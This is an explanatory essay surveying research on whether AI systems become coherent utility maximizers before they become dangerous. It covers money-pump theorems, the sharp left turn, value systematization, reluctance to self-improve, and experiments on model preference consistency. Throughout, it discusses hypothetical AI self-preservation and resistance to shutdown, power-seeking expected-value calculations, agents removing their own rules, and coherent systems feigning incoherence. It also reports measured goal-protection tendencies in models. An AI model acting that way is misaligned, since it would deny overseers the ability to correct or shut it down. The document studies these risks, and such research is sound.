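Thornley, a philosopher, went through the theorems that AI safety writers usually cite. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms. It contains nothing about losing money. Other results constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding losses with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes two of the four axioms. Money-pump arguments are needed to derive all four axioms from avoiding losses, and they rest on assumptions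 that may be false.

Thornley concentrated on the completeness axiom, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. When an agent is indifferent, any small improvement to one option breaks the tie. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may leave them just as undecided. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one is not an expected-utility maximizer.

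A gap seems to expose the agent to a money pump. Suppose the agent owns the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between that and the album, so it may trade both for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then trade the album for the egg. It now has the egg but not the dollar, which is worse than what it started with.

But the agent's preferences never required it to make either swap. Thornley proposed a policy that prevents the loss, under which the agent never chooses an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded the egg and the dollar for the album then refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album.

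He proved that the policy blocks every money pump aimed at completeness and never requires the agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Such an agent gives something up only if the swap leads to at least one option that it doesn't rank below what it gave up. Because its strict preferences are transitive, none of the options the policy forbids is better than that one.

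This affects the other axioms too. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published the most thorough set of money-pump arguments to date, and his arguments for the remaining axioms assume completeness. Thornley concluded that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI systems to be representable as expected-utility maximizers. He traced the opposite belief to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which overlooked completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) later took the same position as Thornley, citing Petersen's more formal 2023 version of the argument.

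Commenters on Thornley's post thought his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. One asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and wouldn't look stupid, and Thornley answered that he was working on it. The same commenter pointed out that a very powerful AI could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one trivial situation that never comes up. Such an AI would not strictly be an expected-utility maximizer, but it would be just as dangerous.

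That last point seems right, and it also limits what Thornley's result implies about danger. An agent that can't rank the egg against the album may still go to great lengths to avoid ending up with neither. The result does affect when coherence might arrive. The pressure that Grace described comes from losses, and in an agent that follows Thornley's policy, that pressure ends while there are still gaps in its preferences. T_c may never come if it means the arrival of expected-utility maximizers, but it could come much earlier if it means the end of predictable losses. Even then, the agent has to remember what it has turned down, which an assistant that starts each session without a record of the last one cannot do.

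### Whether full protection is worth the price

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines how far an AI system would go to protect itself from exploitation. Bales broke the case for expected-utility maximization into three premises: that agents who violate the axioms are open to guaranteed losses, that human-level AI will avoid such losses, and that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility would help people predict its behavior. He rejected all three as stated. The third fails for the reason Shah gave, unless we can say in advance what sort of utility function the system will have.

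Bales challenged the first premise using the axiom of continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to escape any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or smaller still. This may be unwise, but each payment reduces the agent's risk, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales disagreed with Thornley about completeness. He suspected that the money pump works when the aim is only to model what a system will do, though he did not defend this at length.

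His argument against the second premise bears more directly on timing, because it compares the benefits of repairing incoherent preferences with the cost. A circular preference does no harm until someone knows about it and has the right goods to trade. Even a perfectly coherent system can fall for a fraudster or lose money to someone who understands the stock market better. A developer with a limited budget might protect a system better by teaching it finance than by looking for cycles in its preferences.

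Full coherence also takes a lot of computation. Calculating expected utilities exactly becomes intractable when a system's picture of the world is detailed enough, so a real system would have to approximate them or use a coarser picture.

Reform may even look undesirable to the system carrying it out. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its successor. To remove the cycle it has to drop one preference, so it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to replace C with A, but the present system prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse. Grace had raised the same doubt in a note, saying it wasn't clear that a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

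Bales offered looser evidence from institutions. Many company boards survive in competitive markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member is consistent. Democracies change their priorities when the government changes, and they survive competition with other states. He called these arguments handwavy, and they don't settle much, since hardly anyone can offer a board the sequence of trades that would exploit its circular preferences. But they show that a known source of incoherence can persist under competition for a very long time.

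He concluded that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. This leaves a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximization than they would otherwise have been, mostly in situations that they meet often and in which someone might actually exploit them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise argues that maximizing expected utility is not always a sensible use of limited resources.

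### Repair against growth

A claim about pressure says nothing about order until someone compares two speeds, how fast repairs accumulate and how fast capability grows. Neither Grace nor Bales put numbers on them, but a simple model shows which numbers would matter. Suppose a system wastes some share of its effort working against itself, and that this share halves every h months. Suppose its capability doubles every d months, and that it becomes dangerous at K times its present capability. Then

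months until coherent = h × log₂(present waste ÷ waste that counts as coherent)

months until dangerous = d × log₂(K)

Suppose the waste is now 40% and the system counts as coherent at 5%, which takes three halvings. Suppose also that the system becomes dangerous at 16 times its present capability, and that capability doubles every six months. It then becomes dangerous after four doublings, or 24 months. Coherence comes first only if each halving takes less than eight months. If each halving takes a year, the system becomes coherent after 36 months, so it is both dangerous and incoherent for the twelve months before that.

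The two speeds are unlikely to be independent. A more capable system is better at finding its own mistakes, and it handles more money and more important work, so each mistake does more damage. Both effects shorten h. Bales described an opposing effect, in which a more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions and form preferences about them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. He cited research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do.

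If growth in capability keeps adding inconsistencies, a system may never become coherent. Suppose each generation removes half of the inconsistencies it inherits and adds ten new ones. Starting from 100, the count falls to 60, 40, 30 and 25, and approaches 20. The system becomes coherent in three generations if the threshold is 30 inconsistencies, but never does if the threshold is 15, even though each generation is more coherent than the one before.

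The value of h is also unlikely to be the same for every kind of inconsistency, since habits that make a program fail at its tasks will disappear much faster than circular preferences that never affect a score. A goal that shifts only in circumstances nobody has tested could go uncorrected indefinitely. To estimate h for any of these, researchers have to measure the same inconsistency in successive generations of models, and fast repair of one kind is weak evidence about how fast the others will be repaired.

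## From 2021: whether reflection or self-modification makes a system coherent

A system might be able to examine its own goals and reasoning and fix inconsistencies without its developers' help. Researchers call this reflection. A system that became good at it might remove inconsistencies much faster than before, and so could become coherent soon afterwards. Omohundro had expected any self-improving system to repair itself in this way. From 2021 onwards, writers thinking about neural networks argued about whether reflection would unify a system's drives at all, and whether it would come before or after the abilities that make a system dangerous.

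### From a noticed conflict to a changed system

An AI agent that maintains a company's reports might come out of training with one preference for brevity and another for completeness. It might delete a long appendix on Monday and restore it on Tuesday. To stop reversing itself without outside help, the agent has to notice the conflict between its preferences, resolve it and make the resolution last.

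The agent can notice the conflict only if it has a record of both days and can see that two sensible edits work against each other. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions sees only that the report is too long or that its appendix is missing. A current language model can often spot such a contradiction if the record fits in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. A conflict that leaves no written trace is harder to notice, because the agent would have to predict its own behaviour or inspect its own network.

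The agent could settle the conflict by ranking the two preferences, so that completeness always wins. It could also merge them by treating both as ways of helping readers find what they need, and move the appendix to a separate file. Or it could make an exception and keep emails short but reports complete. Language models can propose compromises like these on request, but they may lack a reason to resolve such conflicts on their own, since a model can rank outcomes consistently without working any harder for the ones it ranks highly.

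Current agents are weakest at making the settlement last. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that a person who realises that a belief makes no sense can remove it for good. A language model's correction normally lasts only as long as the context window, unless developers later train the model on it. Many agents can now leave themselves notes for later sessions, which helps, but a note only adds to the text the agent reads. The stock-trading agents described earlier often identified the right goal and still struggled to pursue it. An agent that post-trains other models comes closer to building a repaired successor, although it usually trains them to raise a score that a person has chosen.

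### Skill without self-examination

A system can become extremely capable without any of this. The blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky about an AI rewarded for various accomplishments in the video game Minecraft. They discussed whether it would become a "laser-like" consequentialist, meaning an agent that chooses acts only by their results, or would develop separate drives for food, tools and experience points.

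Yudkowsky judged how consequentialist a system is by whether it reaches the same destination from different starting points. A blender that blends apples well doesn't have a goal of blending apples. But if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the fridge and fetched apples, and did this in several houses, one would suspect that it had that goal. By this standard, he thought, the early language model GPT-2 was much less consequentialist than a person. He thought AlphaGo, the Go program that searches ahead through possible moves, was more consequentialist than people usually are, though only about Go.

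AlphaGo still has no reason to improve itself, because its goal concerns only positions on a Go board, and the program is not part of those positions. But an agent that runs a company for a year also has to plan for its own future conduct.

Yudkowsky expected the Minecraft player's coherence to come mostly from training. If a drive makes the system achieve less during training, enough further training will remove it. The finished player would look coherent to people, if not to a superintelligence. But this works because the game stays the same. Reflection would matter most for conflicts that appear in situations training never covered, which are also the ones that worry people most.

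### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave the best-known account of what might happen in those situations. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some team would eventually build an AI that generalizes far beyond its training and masters fields such as physics and bioengineering well enough to threaten the whole world. Its good behaviour would not generalize along with its capabilities. He called this the sharp left turn.

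He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in games and simulations. The systems learn to let operators remove them from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. When one system then makes the turn, its skills carry over to new fields but its willingness to be shut down does not.

Soares explained the difference by comparing useful thinking to arithmetic. Many unrelated tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately, just as counting apples and counting coins both teach addition, so a system that learns some of these lessons tends to learn the rest. But the lessons serve any goal equally well, and nothing pushes the system towards the goal its developers wanted. A system that can plan will also work out that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and Soares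 expected this reasoning to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

The argument depends on coherence at this last point, where a habit conflicts with a plan and the plan has to override it. If neither consistently overrode the other, the system might resist shutdown sometimes and accept it at other times, which could still be disastrous but would be easier to detect.

Soares's main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, and once they were clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms. This supports his claim that greater intelligence doesn't bring a creature's goals into line with the process that made it. But the example is also a problem for the view that intelligence unifies a creature's drives, because reflection seems to have improved people's beliefs far more than it has simplified their desires. Soares observed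 in a footnote that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but don't want to replace their enjoyment of good meals with calculations about reproduction.

He also did not think the turn required much coherence. Humans far outdo chimpanzees, he wrote, without being very "lawful" in an absolute sense. He added that he was describing only intelligence general enough to be dangerous, not a system that repeatedly improves itself. On this account, a system could reach T_d while about as inconsistent as a person, provided its trained restraints were weaker than its ability to plan.

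Others have argued that alignment generalizes further than capability. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes's review of the debate, attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much the AI learns on its own rather than under supervision. Supervisors can correct a bad generalization when it first appears, but a system that learns alone for months may build a great deal on it before they do. Byrnes was mostly pessimistic.

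### From many narrow values to one broad one

Ngo had complained that theories of utility explained nothing about what happens inside an agent. In *Value systematization* (2023), he described one way a neural network's values might become coherent. The agent would learn to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with roughly the same moral intuitions as other people and ends up caring mainly about total welfare.

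In this process, the pressure toward simplicity conflicts with what Ngo called conservatism, the wish to preserve what one already values. Utilitarians accept conclusions that most people find repugnant because they care about simplicity far more than conservatism.

Ngo expected an AI's early values to stay close to whatever earned reward in training. They might include honesty, obedience, curiosity, a liking for new tools, and perhaps values people rewarded by mistake, such as seeming trustworthy. At first the system would behave acceptably, because a serious betrayal would go against many of its values at once. The danger comes when it merges these values into broader ones. Curiosity, tool-gathering and stockpiling might become "gaining power over the world", while obedience and human morality might become doing what people would have wanted on careful reflection. It would be hard to predict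 which merger a system would make, or to detect it afterwards.

The pressure towards simplicity could come from gradient descent, which tends to find simple solutions. It could also come from a model's written reasoning about how to trade one goal against another, if developers later train the model on that reasoning. Conservatism could come from gradient descent changing a network only a little at a time. Ngo expected early human-level systems to be more conservative than people, because large networks have more capacity than brains and less need to compress their values. Values can also become narrower. A system that wants resources but trains only in settings where money is the sole resource may end up wanting only money. Ngo agreed that all this was very speculative.

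A commenter doubted that an agent that values three things for their own sake would choose to rewrite itself to value a fourth that summarizes them. Someone who loves Alice and Bob may find that the best way to help them is to improve the economy, but the economy remains a means. Ngo replied that the original values are often too poorly defined to preserve. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, but would refuse to push someone in front of it. If they also believe that killing with a lever is morally no different from killing with their hands, they have to revise at least one of these judgments.

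Another participant in the discussion thought one could simply add an exception. Chess experts improve partly this way, by refining their rules and adding special cases. Both methods remove the contradiction, but they lead to very different systems. Ngo's process produces a single broad aim that applies everywhere, whereas an agent that adds an exception for each conflict might eventually have perfectly consistent preferences and still want nothing beyond the tasks it knows.

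A system could become more coherent without changing its behavior. The commenter who had objected to Ngo imagined a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from murdering someone in public. He would always lose more money and power than the thrill is worth, so he could delete the urge and behave exactly as before. An AI that removed a drive like this would still give the same answer to every question its testers had asked.

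### When a rule meets a goal

Suppose an AI wants to make its owner as much money as possible over ten years and refuses to lie. The first preference is about results, and the second is about the AI's own actions. Byrnes considered the argument that when such a system reflects, its preferences about results will override the others. He thought this was probably wrong or at least overstated.

The best support for the argument may be that an agent would protect the two preferences differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* An agent with a rule against lying checks whether each possible act involves a lie. It is not trying to minimize lies, so it may refuse to lie today even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. But the same agent may have no objection to editing itself so that it can lie next year, as long as the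 editing involves no lie. Its money-making goal does extend to next year, which gives it a reason to make the edit. Unless the rule also covers self-modification, the agent could remove it without ever breaking it.

Carlsmith noticed the same gap with successors. An AI averse to lying also has to be averse to building another AI that lies on its behalf. He thought developers who had prevented other kinds of misbehaviour, such as resisting shutdown, could plausibly prevent this too.

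Byrnes answered that a system applies its intelligence to whatever it wants, by methods it is willing to use. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend does not look for loopholes in friendship, and may put all their ingenuity into being a better friend. An AI's non-consequentialist preference can work the same way, though people often picture it as a rule that the AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes. On this view, it matters a great deal whether training produces something like the friend's sincere wish or only a check on each act.

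Carlsmith doubted that coherence theorems could settle the question. An agent that refuses to lie can have consistent preferences at every moment if at three o'clock it cares about not lying at three, and at four it cares about not lying at four. Its utility function changes, but the theorems don't cover changes over time. Like Bales, he thought an agent could often gain more from other improvements than from stricter coherence. He worried about a more ordinary tension between an agent's rules and its other goals. An agent that cannot break the law will have a harder time making money, and a strong optimizer will tend to find the most profitable scheme that the rule fails to cover.

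Carlsmith's framework for when an AI would seek power also bears on the order of arrival. It weighs how much the AI wants the power, how averse it is to the methods, how much it fears failing, and how content it is with behaving well. Suppose that success is worth 10 to the system, failure costs it 5, its aversion to the methods costs it 2 either way, and behaving well is worth 0. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, its expected value is

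0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 2 = −4

and the system behaves well. If the chance rises to 90%, the value becomes

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 2 = 6.5

and the system tries to take power. Its motives are the same in both cases, and it has not become any more coherent. It has only become more capable, or its safeguards have become weaker. This is why Carlsmith put so much weight on limiting what systems of intermediate ability can do. He thought such systems could be safe even with strange motives, much as an image classifier can be reliable without seeing cats the way people do. Relying on strange motives to restrain smarter-than-human systems seemed to him extremely dangerous.

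Byrnes likewise thought that a system could take over without being a pure consequentialist. He was confident that an AI equivalent to a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could permanently stop anyone from building a rival, even though von Neumann had ordinary human motives besides his goals.

### Understanding an argument without acting on it

In 2026, forum participants argued about whether trained habits would survive once a system understood the case for consequentialism. An essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prompted the debate by questioning the assumption that AI models pursue one narrow goal. A critic replied that the messy psychology of current models was irrelevant. The critic argued that a system that did not seek power in some form would be too weak for the most ambitious tasks, and that if someone built a system that was both strong and restrained,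 someone else could build a stronger one without the restraint.

One participant answered with the example of a programming agent. A consequentialist agent would look for the actions most likely to get the software written, and would notice that taking over the world is one of them. An agent shaped by training to write code might agree that this reasoning was valid but keep writing code because its training hadn't made it care about the conclusion, just as people often don't act on arguments they can't refute.

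The participant conceded that the evidence from humans is mixed. Reaching the Moon requires reasoning backwards from the desired result, but experts in established fields mostly recognize the right move at once, and working everything out from its consequences is often a sign of a novice. The critic thought the power of consequentialism is clearest in cut-throat competition with few limits on time or resources, not in these cases.

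The two were largely answering different questions. The programming agent shows that one system can be capable and remain unmoved, which is a reason to expect a period between T_d and T_c. The critic's point about competitors concerns how long that period can last once many developers are building systems. It gives no reason to think the first dangerous system will be a consequentialist. Neither side offered a measurement.

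How firmly such habits hold may depend on where a model's abilities come from. Byrnes attributed about 99% of the competent behaviour of current language models to imitating people. He illustrated this with made-up odds of producing a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1% after it has learned to predict text, and 30% after all the reinforcement learning. On those numbers, text prediction accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95%. A model that learns mainly by imitation also picks up ordinary human habits, including dismissing clever arguments for terrible acts. Byrnes expected this protection to weaken as developers select more heavily for success at tasks. It would be absent from the "brain-like" systems he expected next, which would learn entirely from reward and keep changing their own weights as they worked.

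### Whether a divided system wants a coherent successor

The strongest sceptical claim is that minds like ours do not want to become utility maximizers. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), a forum post by DragonGod, describes values as context-dependent influences on decisions and argues that immutable final goals may be an unnatural form for intelligence. Mammals, for example, value play, friendship and safety for their own sake, although evolution could have given them the single goal of spreading their genes. DragonGod would refuse a pill that turned its taker into a maximizer of one simple utility function, and expects other systems with changeable values to refuse it too. The post calls all this low-confidence speculation.

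One commenter proposed a middle position in which an agent tends to resolve the contradictions it notices among the things it currently cares about, so its drives conflict less often. But the agent would not make itself a utility maximizer in every respect, because that would go against its existing preferences. Another commenter thought that a superintelligence would examine its jumble of drives and tidy them up to get more of what it wanted. DragonGod replied that this assumed the conclusion, since nobody had shown that a system with changeable values would want fixed ones.

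But a system that refuses the pill could still build a utility maximizer instead of becoming one. One participant in the discussion said that people aren't utility maximizers and are building AI anyway. DragonGod objected that nobody knows how to design a utility maximizer, and that training doesn't produce one. The participant answered that weakly coherent AI systems might work out how to build one soon after reaching human level.

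A system with conflicting goals would have to consider which of them a successor would keep. Suppose it splits its effort 50/30/20 among three goals and could build a successor twice as effective. If the successor keeps the same split, every goal gets twice as much as before. If it keeps only the first goal, that goal gets four times as much and the other two get nothing. Whether the system would build the second kind of successor depends on how it makes decisions. It won't if each goal has a veto, but it might if whichever goal is most active at the time controls the decision, as DragonGod's picture suggests. Merging the goals can also go wrong by accident, since a successor that trades the three off at a fixed rate may put all its effort into the one that is easiest to satisfy.

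### Why an AI might decline to self-improve

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought that this kind of doubt could stop self-improvement altogether. He first posted *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* in May 2023, and Lawfare published a version a year later. The usual argument is that any AI would want to improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replied that a misaligned successor threatens the AI that builds it, just as a misaligned AI threatens people.

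It makes little difference whether the AI builds a separate successor or rewrites its own code. Salib explained in a comment on the forum version that the new system may not share the old one's goals in either case. If its goals have changed, it will want to protect the new ones. The original AI might hope to foresee the change and stop just before it, but it could not count on this unless it had learned to read its own network reliably.

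A rough calculation shows when such caution pays. Let m be how many times more effective the successor would be, and q the chance that it ends up with goals the original doesn't care about at all. If the original cares only about expected results, building the successor is worthwhile when

m × (1 − q) > 1

With q at 40%, a successor 1.5 times as effective isn't worth building (0.9), but one twice as effective is (1.2). The system could also wait until it is better at checking its successors. If waiting loses a tenth of the value and reduces q to 5%, the result is 0.9 × 2 × 0.95 = 1.71, so it should wait. If it would instead lose half the value to a rival while waiting, the result is only 0.95, so it should build now. The system's reluctance to build a successor therefore depends heavily on competition and weakens as the expected gain grows.

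Forum critics described other ways AI systems could improve despite the risk to their goals. A system can run faster or on more processors with little risk of changing its goals. An AI with a very simple goal can check more easily that its successor shares it, and an AI that doesn't try to preserve its goals has no reason to avoid the risk, so these two kinds may be the first to improve themselves. Developers can also improve a system whether or not it agrees.

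Salib's argument also assumes a system that already cares what its goals will be in the future, which requires quite stable goals. An early system whose goals shift with the context may not be reluctant to build a successor, and might do so simply because someone asked it to.

He treated the order of a different pair of events as important. On the Lawfare podcast he said that if AI systems can recognize the risk of self-improvement before they can carry it out, the danger of runaway self-improvement should be somewhat lower than the standard story suggests. Avoiding self-modification because of that risk would also delay T_c, since a system would keep its inconsistencies for longer.

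### Before or after the dangerous skills

One forum writer expected agents based on neural networks to stay incoherent until long after they became superintelligent. In this writer's view, such agents do whatever they are compelled to do in the moment and cannot introspect. Training would not make them coherent, though they might eventually make themselves coherent. This view assumes that training for capability adds little coherence and that a system can become superintelligent without learning to examine itself. AlphaGo supports the second assumption within a single game, but the assumption looks weaker for agents that have to run long projects, since much of that work is finding and correcting their own mistakes.

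Writers who expect reflection to arrive with the dangerous skills assume that examining oneself is much like examining anything else. They reason that a system that can find a subtle fault in a million lines of someone else's software should be able to find one in its own records. Ngo thought it reasonable to expect that highly capable minds would have ways of noticing and correcting thinking that doesn't make sense. But this argument covers only noticing a conflict and perhaps settling it. A system must also be motivated to make the repair and have some way to make it permanent.

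Permanently fixing an AI's flaws seems like the slowest step, even to people who are sure it will happen. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AIs will eventually be able to change themselves freely, perhaps by learning to edit their own mess of weights or by designing a more comprehensible AI. It predicts that they probably will do so, though not in ways people would like. In the forum discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a commenter expected AI to be able to take over before it could build a stronger AI that perfectly shared its values, and noted that Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, becomes dangerous before it has solved its own alignment problem.

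If that is right, T_d comes before T_c for any system that has to redesign itself to become coherent. But goals could become stable sooner by simpler means, because a group of agents can keep to a written plan without changing their weights.

Even a system that has the skill may not use it until late. Ngo compared this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. An AI might likewise keep its loose collection of mostly decent values through training and testing, because nothing there forces it to choose among them. It would work out what it really wanted only once it had the power to get it.

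## From 2023: experiments on whether more capable models are more coherent

Most of the arguments so far rest on thought experiments. Starting in 2023, researchers tried to measure whether AI systems become more coherent as they get more capable.

### A survey of 60 creatures, people, institutions and models

Sohl-Dickstein suspected that getting smarter makes an agent less coherent, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He began with a survey because neither intelligence nor coherence had an accepted objective measure. Four volunteers listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. All of them had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis,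 and he shuffled the lists.

Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, the smarter one group judged an entry to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. The coherence raters also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar rated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study of subjective judgements by a small and homogeneous group, and the coherence raters often disagreed with each other.

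Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* offered several explanations for its results that don't require smarter things to be less coherent. The raters may have judged simple behaviour to be more coherent. An oak tree that needs water will never pull a lever that dispenses it, but people may still call the tree coherent because its behaviour is easy to describe. Smarter creatures also live in more varied surroundings, so observers see them do more varied things. The trend among institutions could come from how the volunteer picked them. An institution can become famous by being clever or by being single-minded, and one that is neither is rarely picked. The famous ones would then show a trade-off between the two qualities even if institutions in general had none.

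Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion was partly reassuring. He wrote that a coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests, whereas incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development. One reader asked whether the incoherence of the image generator DALL-E 2 had been obvious at every stage, and added that a clever coherent system could pretend to be incoherent. The second objection matters more for timing, because a developer who took apparent incoherence as proof that T_c had not arrived would be wrong in the most dangerous case.

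He also thought people should start to worry about the more frightening kind of misalignment if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, perhaps through reflection.

### Preferences that fit one scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that one kind of coherence, preference consistency, does rise with scale. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary language models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to choose between two descriptions at a time by answering "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose one description over the other.

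They then looked for a single scale of values that could reproduce these probabilities. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some wavering, and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1 and AI property rights have 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

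The better a model did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the more accurately a scale of this kind predicted its choices. Preference cycles also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled triads in the largest models. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triads, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circular.

In other results, the models behaved more like the expected-utility maximizers of the early arguments. Larger models valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted value of its possible outcomes. This held even when the question didn't state the probabilities, as with an election that several candidates might win. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than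 60% of the time.

Some of the values that emerged were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their strongly held preferences had reversed, which hints at the goal protection Omohundro expected. Mazeika and colleagues stressed that this result did not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

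However, a system can avoid preference cycles without caring about the outcomes it compares. One that always chose the longer description, for example, would have no cycles. The method can also make position bias look like indifference. If a model always answers "A", swapping the order of the two outcomes produces an even split, even though the model hasn't compared them.

### Changing the question slightly

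*Incoherent Values?* tested whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues had found would extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a village getting a clinic to it getting a library should also prefer a better-equipped clinic to the same library. The study used 100 of the original outcomes and added three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Models compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given outcome and statement if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome got better.

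The results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show the share of these comparisons that each model passed:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The full-sized model did worse than Mini in both settings, so coherence did not simply rise with scale. Reasoning before answering made more difference than model size, and Nano with reasoning did better than both larger models did without it.

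The test is strict because a model must complete six steps in a row without a dip. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so the figures are compatible with mostly orderly preferences. They also depend on another model, GPT-5.5, which helped decide which versions counted as better. Still, the figures weaken the claim that coherent values emerge from scale. They also complicate the idea of a single T_c for each model, because a developer can make the same model noticeably more coherent by switching on its reasoning.

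Mazeika and colleagues took the museum result as a sign that models use their utilities to make decisions. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, described earlier, found that models' finer rankings of countries and policies had no such effect on their effort. But Zhou and Ackerman also told models that a winning entry would fund something harmful, choosing causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Judges preferred these entries to ones with no sponsor in only 40.5% of comparisons, even though refusals had been filtered out. A broad aversion to harm thus seems to have affected the models' work.

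Researchers have found similar instability when models judge other people's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay, in examples involving flights, apartments and hotels. The answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarize faithfully. This shows that a fluent and capable model can handle values inconsistently, though it doesn't reveal what the models themselves prefer.

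*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in which scores for a model's cultural alignment shifted greatly with the format and phrasing of the questions. It also cites evidence that many pairwise choices give a more reliable ranking than direct ratings, which supports the method Mazeika and colleagues used. Larger models seem to contradict themselves less often on a fixed list of choices, and to that extent Sohl-Dickstein's warning sign has appeared. It is much less clear that they apply the same values to questions outside the list.

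### Dividing errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the survey with a calculation of error-incoherence, the measure introduced earlier:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one trained model repeatedly on the same task.

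Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, for a total error of 0.10 and an error-incoherence of 10%. A better model has a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.009, for a total error of 0.01 and an error-incoherence of 90%. The better model has less of both kinds of error, but the mistakes it does make are far more likely to be ones it wouldn't repeat.

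For a single test that a model either passes or fails, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If the model passes 9 of 30 attempts, its pass rate is 0.3. The squared bias is 0.7² = 0.49, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the error is their sum, 0.70. Dividing the variance by the error gives 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.3. Over many such tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a success if the model tried again.

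This also exposes a weakness of the measure. When a test is scored only as pass or fail, a model that fails every time scores zero on error-incoherence, whether it was pursuing another goal, didn't know the answer, or made a different mistake on each attempt.

Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They also included SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real software bugs and unit tests check the result, and safety questions, such as whether the model is willing to let people disconnect it. The models attempted each question or task at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, they made three attempts with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

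In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt, so the result of a single test of its attitude to shutdown would have been close to random.

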